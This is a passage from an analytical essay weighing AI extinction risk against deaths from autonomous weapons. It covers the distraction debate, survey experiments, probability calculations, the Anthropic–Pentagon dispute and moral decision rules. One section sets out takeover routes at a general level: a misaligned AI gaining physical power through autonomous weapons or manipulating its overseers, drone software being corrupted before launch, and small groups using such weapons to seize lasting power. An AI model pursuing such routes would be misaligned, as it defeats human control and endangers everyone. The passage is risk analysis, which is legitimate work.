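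Staff totals for autonomous weapons are hard to interpret for a different reason. Governments send diplomats and military lawyers to the Geneva talks, but some of these officials are there to prevent a treaty. Adding their salaries to the campaigners' budgets would make autonomous weapons look less neglected than they are.

AI safety probably has the larger budget, and in the formula a larger budget raises the risk of extinction needed to favour spending more on it. Suppose the two problems are equally tractable and autonomous weapons will cause an expected 100,000 extra deaths by 2100. If AI safety already gets ten times as much money, an extra dollar spent on it saves more people now alive than a dollar spent on autonomous weapons only if the risk of extinction is above 0.012%. If it gets a hundred times as much, the risk has to be above 0.12%, the sceptics' median estimate of existential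 risk from AI in the 2023 debate.

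## Does attention to one danger come at the expense of the other?

Reading about human extinction from AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about the harm AI does now. It is still unclear whether attention to extinction takes money and legislators' time away from addressing that harm. The two dangers overlap because autonomous weapons could make a larger catastrophe more likely, so some measures would reduce both.

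### The distraction argument

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that this could do harm because surveillance, biased decisions, job losses and military misuse of AI would get less attention. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only some problems, and funders have to choose. People also tend to focus on what others are focusing on, so one dramatic subject can take up a whole field's attention.

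Richards and colleagues object to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, but not to research on that risk. They say governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is so unlikely. But that spending is low partly because earlier surveys found most of the large asteroids.

Other critics suspect the motives of the people giving the warnings. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises, called such talk fearmongering. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers. The committee behind that warning did not, however, rule out a catastrophe.

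The argument that attention to extinction comes at the expense of work on present harms requires four claims: money, expertise and legislative time are limited; talk of extinction raises the share that goes to preventing it; the increase comes out of work on present harms rather than an unrelated budget; and those resources would have done more good there. Research could settle the first three claims, but the fourth also depends on how likely extinction is and whose lives count.

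Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a version that is more about power than budgets. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they call for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
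- Politicians write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than talk of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also gained great influence on policy while playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

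Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. They also cite search trends and the funding of AI ethics organisations, which had held steady or grown. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest in present harms could have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Legislators still spent time on the bill that the governor vetoed.

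Both sides have their own interests. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and one of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google.

### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

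One group of participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. In the third study, participants gave all three ratings.

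The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the ratings. The last column shows whether the change was statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
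| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, while their concern about immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study supports the distraction argument, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The simple average of those two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so any such effect is probably small.

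*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion, because the results are mixed and each participant read only a handful of headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name are bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results may not apply to autonomous weapons.

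Warnings about extinction may also compete poorly for the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement. Concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### What surveys can't show about budgets

Survey ratings don't force people to choose between dangers the way a limited budget does, because a respondent can give every danger a ten. Hoes and Gilardi's first two studies also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but their main test of distraction uses the ratings. Budgets can also change when public opinion doesn't, because a few large donors or officials may decide where the money goes.

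A good test would compare funding and legislation before and after a surge of interest in extinction risk, ideally against similar agencies or countries that had no such surge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites an argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, even if the public still worries about those harms.

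Lack of attention does not seem to be the main obstacle to regulating autonomous weapons. A US Senate committee approved rules for them in June 2026, and governments debated the weapons in Geneva in November, while the heads of AI companies were arguing about how to slow down AI. The Geneva talks did not produce binding rules because powerful countries opposed them. More attention might help change those countries' positions, but diverting it from extinction risk wouldn't remove their military reasons for opposing a treaty.

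### How autonomous weapons could lead to a larger catastrophe

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can increase existential risk by making other dangers worse, even if nobody builds a superintelligent machine. Autonomous weapons might do this by starting an arms race. A country that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy weapons before testing them fully and to pressure the companies that supply its AI.

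There are already some signs of this pressure. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. But if those safeguards only limit what users may do with a model, loosening them doesn't make the model more likely to pursue its own goals. A race would make a loss of control more likely only if it also weakened training and testing.

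Warnings about extinction could also make autonomous weapons more dangerous, which would be a more serious harm than distraction. The *Nature* editorial argued that talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race to develop it, including for military uses. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many warnings, such as those about AI-designed pathogens, don't describe AI as all-powerful.

Rapid escalation does not require advanced AI. Richards and colleagues think that AI in a nuclear strike system is more likely to cause a disaster if it is flawed than if it is superintelligent. They mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a simple program that sets off bombs under fixed conditions. Autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads could still contribute to such a disaster by accidentally escalating a conflict, as the researcher Gerald Mako fears.

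Autonomous weapons could also give a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, physical power it would otherwise lack. Richards and colleagues doubt that AI could cause extinction, partly because it "cannot physically hunt us", and Vermeer's team at RAND thought it would need control of physical systems to do so. A large stock of weapons that work without soldiers would remove part of that obstacle. Richards and colleagues expect people to notice and intervene before handing over such weapons, but Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligent AI could manipulate the people in charge.

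Taking over the weapons might not be easy, however. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas for an operator's signal, so nobody could have hijacked them by radio in flight. An attacker would have had to corrupt their software before launch. Small drones are also an unlikely means of killing everyone, because they need explosives, batteries and somebody to maintain them.

A seizure of power by a small group seems more plausible. Dictators and coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey them, and soldiers sometimes refuse. With enough autonomous weapons, a few people could do without most of those soldiers. If nobody could ever overthrow the resulting dictatorship, it would be an existential catastrophe.

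### Adding the link to the calculation

Each of these routes is a chain of events, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. A calculation therefore needs conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each step if the previous one has happened.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that automated forces clash by accident. If they do, there is a 5% chance that the clash grows into a war between nuclear powers. If that happens, there is a 10% chance that the war turns nuclear and kills a billion people. The annual chance of a billion deaths is then:

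0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 0.005%

The expected loss is 50,000 deaths a year, five times the upper end of the middle estimate for deaths that autonomy adds directly. These percentages are invented, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold.

The effect on extinction risk is much smaller. In 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about 54 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. Dividing 0.005% by 54 gives an annual extinction risk of about 0.00009%, less than a tenth of 0.001%.

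Conditional probabilities can also cover every route at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that autonomous weapons come into widespread use, and the risk of extinction from AI is 0.0011% if they do and 0.0009% if they don't. The total risk is (0.5 × 0.0011%) + (0.5 × 0.0009%) = 0.001%. If the weapons never spread, the risk would be 0.0009%, so they account for a tenth of the total risk, or 8,300 expected deaths.

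Attributing the 8,300 deaths to autonomous weapons is valid only if the weapons cause the difference between the 0.0011% and 0.0009% probabilities of AI catastrophe. Rapid progress in AI would make both autonomous weapons and an AI catastrophe more likely, so the two would tend to occur together even if neither affected the other. If the 8,300 deaths are added to the harm from autonomous weapons, they must also be subtracted from the harm of AI catastrophe to avoid counting them twice.

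The link can change the value of working on autonomous weapons. The weapons programme in the earlier comparison saved 2,000 people by preventing 2% of the direct deaths. If it also removed 2% of the extinction risk that the weapons cause, it would save another 166. But if the total extinction risk were 1% and the weapons still caused a tenth of it, the programme would save another 166,000. For someone who believes the risk is that high, preventing extinction would be the main reason to work on autonomous weapons, although the AI safety programme would still save more people (830,000).

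### Policies that help with both dangers, and policies that conflict

Keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest shared measure. Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction a priority, expect nearly everyone to agree on it. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would make this a legal requirement in the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft doesn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate bill proposed such a ban.

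Several of the committee's other rules would also serve both aims. People would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Investigators could use such records to determine whether software had chosen the wrong target, and engineers could use them to learn how AI behaves outside the laboratory.

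The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so there could be more of these weapons even if each one were safer. The office that would test them faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. A rule that people must be able to stop a weapon is hard to follow when jamming blocks communications.

Other policies reduce one danger but make another worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models and training data. These might keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them, but would also make AI companies harder to scrutinise and could protect monopolies. The limits would probably do little about cheap drones, which can run on much smaller models.

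Research to make autonomous weapons more reliable could prevent accidental deaths, but it would also give armies fewer reasons not to use them and make the weapons more useful to anyone trying to seize power. Someone concerned mainly about civilians in current wars might support this research, while someone concerned mainly about a permanent dictatorship might oppose it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

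In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company that often warns about catastrophic risk, fought the US government over autonomous weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic based its refusal on the limits of current AI, not on the risk of extinction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and says fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He argues that today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and cannot match the judgement of trained troops. He had offered to help the Pentagon make such systems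 more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei says had never been applied to an American company. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Officials argued that the government, not a technology company, should control military operations. This is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But it doesn't follow that a supplier must sell a product for uses it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier.

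The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and called the record it submitted to justify its actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expected the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

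The dispute is some evidence against the distraction argument. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so its concern about future catastrophe didn't stop it from taking a costly position on weapons. But one company's choice doesn't show how governments or donors divide their money, and Anthropic may also have wanted to protect its reputation.

The refusal probably had little direct effect on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had said it did not intend to use Claude for them, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September. An official said soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok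 faster.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that, under the contract, the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so the contract may rule out very little.

A customer punished the supplier that had stricter limits, and that supplier's competitors took over the work. An arms race could weaken safeguards in the same way. Legislation could prevent that by holding every supplier's systems to the same standard. The Senate committee's rules would do so, but they would still allow fully autonomous weapons.

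## Do other moral and decision rules rank the two differently?

Rules that focus on the worst outcome tend to rank AI catastrophe first, while moral views that compare one person's complaint with another's tend to rank autonomous weapons first. Risk aversion can support either ranking, because some people think the future could turn out worse than extinction.

Most of the examples below reuse the earlier figures of a 0.001% risk of extinction, which amounts to 83,000 expected deaths among people alive today, and 100,000 expected deaths from autonomous weapons over the same period.

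### Maximin

Under maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. If only people alive today count, nothing is worse than extinction, so an action that ruled it out would rank above any reduction in deaths from weapons, even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion.

No real programme can rule out extinction, though. The AI programme in the earlier comparison would cut the risk from 0.001% to 0.00099%, and even a programme that removed the whole risk from AI would leave the risks from asteroids and engineered diseases. Extinction remains the worst possible outcome whichever programme gets the money, so maximin ranks the two equally. Maximin is also far too cautious for ordinary life, since nobody who followed it would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

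### The precautionary principle

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, anyone whose activity creates a possible risk has to prove that the activity is safe, and regulators must act even without evidence that serious harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects this rule because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. This problem arises with both AI catastrophe and autonomous weapons. Releasing a powerful AI model might lead to catastrophe, but delaying it might lead to deaths it would have prevented. Autonomous weapons might kill the wrong people, but so might the cruder weapons that armies would use instead.

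In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for a narrower principle: precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and pay off much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The first reason relies on expected value, so it is not an alternative to it. The principle clearly covers AI catastrophe, but it would also cover an accidental clash between autonomous weapons that grew into a world war.

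For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators buy an "option" by paying to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A government could, for example, set up the legal powers and monitoring needed to halt a dangerous training run, without halting any now. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.001% might well support that if it were cheap. How much to pay still depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

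### Risk-weighted utility

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, in which the weight also depends on how the outcome ranks among the others. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who must choose between two nature reserves. She is certain to see 49 new species at the first and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at the second. The second has the higher expected number, 50, yet it seems reasonable to choose the first, even if every new species would give her the same pleasure.

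Suppose an option has three outcomes, with utilities from *u₁* (worst) to *u₃* (best) and probabilities *p₁* to *p₃*. Then:

REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which is the least the person can get, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the function R applied to the chance of getting at least that improvement. If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = xᵏ and *k* is more than 1, uncertain improvements count for less, so the person is risk-averse. With *k* = 1.5, an even chance has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.5, so Sheila would be as happy with 35 species for certain as with an even chance of 100.

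For a very small chance of disaster, the formula multiplies the expected loss by *k*. With *k* = 1.5, the 83,000 expected deaths from extinction count as about 124,500, while the figure of 100,000 deaths from weapons barely changes if the toll is fairly predictable. Moderate risk aversion therefore reverses this ranking, but only because the two numbers were already close.

This weighting doesn't reverse the earlier comparison of two programmes at the same price, in which the AI programme saved 830 people and the weapons programme 2,000, because the 830 would count as only 1,245. The AI programme would come out ahead only if *k* were above 2.4, which corresponds to the attitude of someone who would settle for 19 species for certain instead of an even chance of 100.

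### When extinction is not the worst outcome

The result changes again if future generations count, because then a long future full of suffering may be worse than no future. Pettigrew models four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy life. The last column applies the formula with *k* = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
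| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so it dominates the expected value. But for the risk-averse person, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one.

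Suppose a charity lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, and the other three futures become more likely in proportion. This adds about a billion years of extremely happy life in expected value. It also makes the miserable future slightly more likely, and with *k* = 1.5 that outweighs the other effects. By this measure, the charity makes things worse, and a charity that brought about a painless end to humanity would make them better. In this model, the ranking flips when *k* is about 1.41. At that value, Sheila would be as happy with 38 species for certain as with an even chance of 100, which is not an extreme attitude to risk.

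Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that one of the assumptions in the argument for extinction must be wrong, and he remains agnostic. The result is also somewhat sensitive to the numbers used. Preventing extinction would again rank higher at *k* = 1.5 if art, science and other achievements made the happy future about three times as valuable and nothing made the miserable one correspondingly worse.

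Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a better reply. Someone who fears a miserable future can work against it directly, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from miserable futures to good or middling ones is better than shifting it to extinction. They add that trying to hasten extinction would probably involve violence and could itself lead to a miserable future.

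This reply could favour work on autonomous weapons. In Pettigrew's example of a miserable future, a small oligarchy enslaves nearly everyone, and a large stock of weapons that need no soldiers could help such a group stay in power. A risk-averse person who cares about future generations might therefore put work on autonomous weapons ahead of work on preventing extinction, mainly to prevent a dictatorship rather than to save soldiers.

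### When nobody knows the probability

Risk aversion concerns known probabilities. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown ones, and estimates of AI catastrophe are notoriously unreliable. One common rule for such cases starts with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The person works out the expected loss at both ends of the range and combines them:

loss = α × (lowest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (highest expected loss)

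She is averse to ambiguity if α is below 0.5. Suppose α is 0.25 and she thinks the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is between 0.0001% and 0.01%. The expected loss is then between 8,300 and 830,000 deaths, and the formula gives about 625,000. For autonomous weapons, the middle estimate is between 74,000 and 740,000 extra deaths by 2100, and the formula gives about 574,000. The two results are close because the rule depends mostly on the top of each range. If her range for extinction went up to even 0.1%, the formula would give a much higher figure for AI than for autonomous weapons.

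Aversion to ambiguity makes AI catastrophe look like a worse danger, but it can also count against AI safety work if nobody knows how well the work succeeds. Suppose the risk is known to be 0.001%, but the programme might remove anywhere from none to 2% of it. The expected number of people saved is then between zero and 1,660. An ambiguity-averse person who gives three quarters of the weight to zero values the programme at 415 lives, half its expected value of 830.

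### Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill?

All of these rules compare outcomes, but many opponents of autonomous weapons object to how the weapons kill, whatever the death toll. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that respect for human dignity depends on the process behind a killing as well as on the result. It argues that whoever takes a life should understand what a life is worth and what its loss means, which a machine can't do, and that the machine's software reduces people to data points. This objection would apply even if the weapons never made a mistake.

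Human Rights Watch also argues that autonomous weapons leave a gap in accountability, because it is hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a system that nobody fully understands, and hard to sue the programmers.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. The second rule matters for cases like the strike in Zaporizhzhia, because a propane tank at a petrol station is neither a person nor a military object by nature. According to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), the ICRC and the United Nations have warned that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", although neither wants to ban every autonomous weapon.

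Defenders of the weapons reply that it would be wrong to let more people die so that a human can do the killing. If better target recognition would save 250 civilians a year in Ukraine, the dignity of those civilians matters too. Human soldiers often kill without compassion, as in the drone attacks on civilians in Kherson. Human Rights Watch accepts that people violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but points out that they can also respect them and face the consequences when they don't.

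The objection is harder to sustain because part of it also applies to older weapons. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. A gunner who shells a distant trench doesn't know who is in it either, and the shell has no understanding of life, but the gunner does choose the place and time. That difference seems a better reason to insist on tight limits on time and area than to treat the two kinds of killing as morally far apart.

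The dignity objection also doesn't settle how autonomous weapons compare with extinction. Its supporters generally mean it as a limit on what anyone may do, and a government can obey that limit by not using the weapons while still spending its entire safety budget on preventing extinction. One could instead treat the objection as making each death worse. With 1,000 to 10,000 extra deaths a year and a 0.001% annual risk of extinction, each death by machine would then have to count as much as 8 to 83 other deaths for the two dangers to be equal.

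### Comparing complaints instead of totals

Some moral philosophers refuse to add up harms to different people. They ask how strong a complaint each person could make about a decision, and give priority to the person with the strongest one. The best-known theory of this kind is contractualism, which holds that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects.

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) motivates such views with an example of a runaway train. A bystander can stop the train and make all the passengers late, or let it kill a man lying unconscious on the track. Most people think she must stop it however many passengers there are, even if their delays would add up to more harm than one death.

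Curran then applies the idea to AI. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research has an expected value of 50 lives, five times that of the treatment. But each patient can complain of certain death without the treatment, while each citizen can complain only of an added 1-in-2-million risk of death without the research. On a view that never adds complaints together, the philanthropist should pay for the treatment.

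Other versions allow some adding of harms across people. Ten people facing quadriplegia might together outweigh one person facing death, because the two harms are similar enough in seriousness. Curran denies that a tiny risk of death is close enough to near-certain death to be added up against it. If a child is choking on the far side of a road, a passer-by must cross to help her, despite a small chance that a car will hit him. He couldn't fairly put that risk ahead of her much greater one.

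Autonomous weapons are a less clear case than the dying patients, since nobody knows in advance whom they will kill. But the risk falls mostly on soldiers. The middle estimate implies 250 to 2,500 extra Ukrainian deaths a year. If nearly all were among 500,000 soldiers (an assumed number), each soldier would face an annual risk of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, which is 50 to 500 times the 1 in 100,000 risk that everyone faces from an AI catastrophe. Preventing 2% of those deaths would reduce each soldier's risk by far more than a 1% cut in the AI risk would reduce anyone's.

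On these views, though, both dangers may rank below other causes. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* argues that contractualism favours charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, because we can be confident that they help very poor people a great deal. Any particular future person has so small a chance of ever existing that their claim hardly counts.

A high risk of extinction doesn't automatically change the result because, as Curran points out, the strength of a complaint depends on how much an action would *reduce* the risk. But if a government could cut a 10% risk to 5% and didn't, each citizen could complain about an extra 1 in 20 chance of death, a stronger complaint than any of those soldiers has.

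### Risks that will surely kill someone

The main objection to comparing individual risks is that small risks can add up to certain deaths. Suppose each of 8.3 billion people has a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from a contaminated medicine. About 83,000 will die. But each person can complain only about a tiny risk, so on this view we should save one person who faces certain death instead of all 83,000. A reader commenting on *If contractualism then AMF* calls this the "statistical lives problem".

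Some philosophers avoid this by considering the complaints of whoever will actually die. In the medicine case, there are then about 83,000 full-strength complaints. Drone deaths are similar, because there are many separate attacks and some people will almost certainly die. Extinction is different, since AI will kill either everyone or nobody. Curran therefore discounts each complaint by the chance that nothing happens. The philanthropist couldn't tell the ten patients that he let them die to save others, because he almost certainly saved no one.

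The medicine and the extinction risk have the same expected number of deaths, but the medicine generates far stronger complaints. Curran thinks this is less strange than it looks, because expected deaths matter only as a guide to what will happen. But the approach has the same flaw as ignoring small probabilities. People who used it to dismiss each of many separate dangers could end up facing a large total risk of extinction.

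### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it?

Extinction would kill everyone, so in one sense the risk is shared equally. A farmer who never uses AI faces the same 1 in 100,000 chance of death as the owner of an AI company, even though the owner benefits more from AI. Harm from autonomous weapons falls mainly on soldiers and on civilians who live near a war. Human Rights Watch says that biased training data could make the weapons more dangerous for people of colour and people with disabilities. Someone who thinks harm is worse when it falls on a few people, especially those who are already badly off, has a reason to give extra weight to harm from the weapons.

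Both risks raise a problem of consent. Pettigrew describes eight climbers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide whether to go on, knowing that if she falls, all of them will be badly hurt. Five would take the risk and three would not, and she has no time to ask. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a person who chooses for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to say that she should not expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. That would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

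AI developers resemble the leader, with everyone else on the rope. The comparison is fair if the risk is 1% but weaker if it is 0.001%, because drivers expose pedestrians to small risks every day without asking them. With autonomous weapons, a volunteer soldier has accepted some danger, but a conscript may not have, and the student who died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had not agreed to any.

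### Dividing effort, and what it costs

If someone who isn't sure which view is right averages them, weighted by her confidence in each, the view with the largest numbers usually determines the result. A view that simply forbids something can't be included in the average, because it has no numbers. She could instead divide money between the causes, perhaps in proportion to her confidence in the views that favour each.

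*Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden 2019) shows that splitting donations between charities lowers expected value in simple cases, because every dollar given to the second-best charity would have done more good at the best one. Snowden also thinks people should not be risk-averse when someone else's welfare is at stake. The table shows how much expected value is lost by splitting money between the two programmes compared earlier, assuming half the money does half the good.

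| Risk of extinction | All money to AI safety | Half to each | All money to weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 830 lives | 1,415 lives | 2,000 lives |
| 0.01% | 8,300 lives | 5,150 lives | 2,000 lives |

Splitting the money evenly saves 585 fewer lives than the best choice if the risk is 0.001%, and 3,150 fewer if it is 0.01%. It avoids the worst mistake, which is to give nothing to AI safety when the risk is 0.01% and save 6,300 fewer lives than the best choice. Someone who wanted to minimize her largest possible shortfall would instead give about 84% to AI safety, which would limit the shortfall to about 1,000 lives.

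Dividing money between the two causes makes more sense for a government than for a small donor. A large budget can exhaust the best opportunities in one field, so the next dollar may do more good in the other. A $1,000 donation is too small to do that, and other people's money is already spread across both causes. If the donor thinks they neglect one cause, she can best correct the balance by giving it the whole $1,000.

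Some choices can't be divided, such as whether a government signs a treaty on autonomous weapons. A government that thinks the dignity objection has a fair chance of being right can refuse to use weapons that target people and still spend its money on AI safety. The drawbacks of that policy are mostly military, and they could be serious for a country at war whose enemy uses such weapons.
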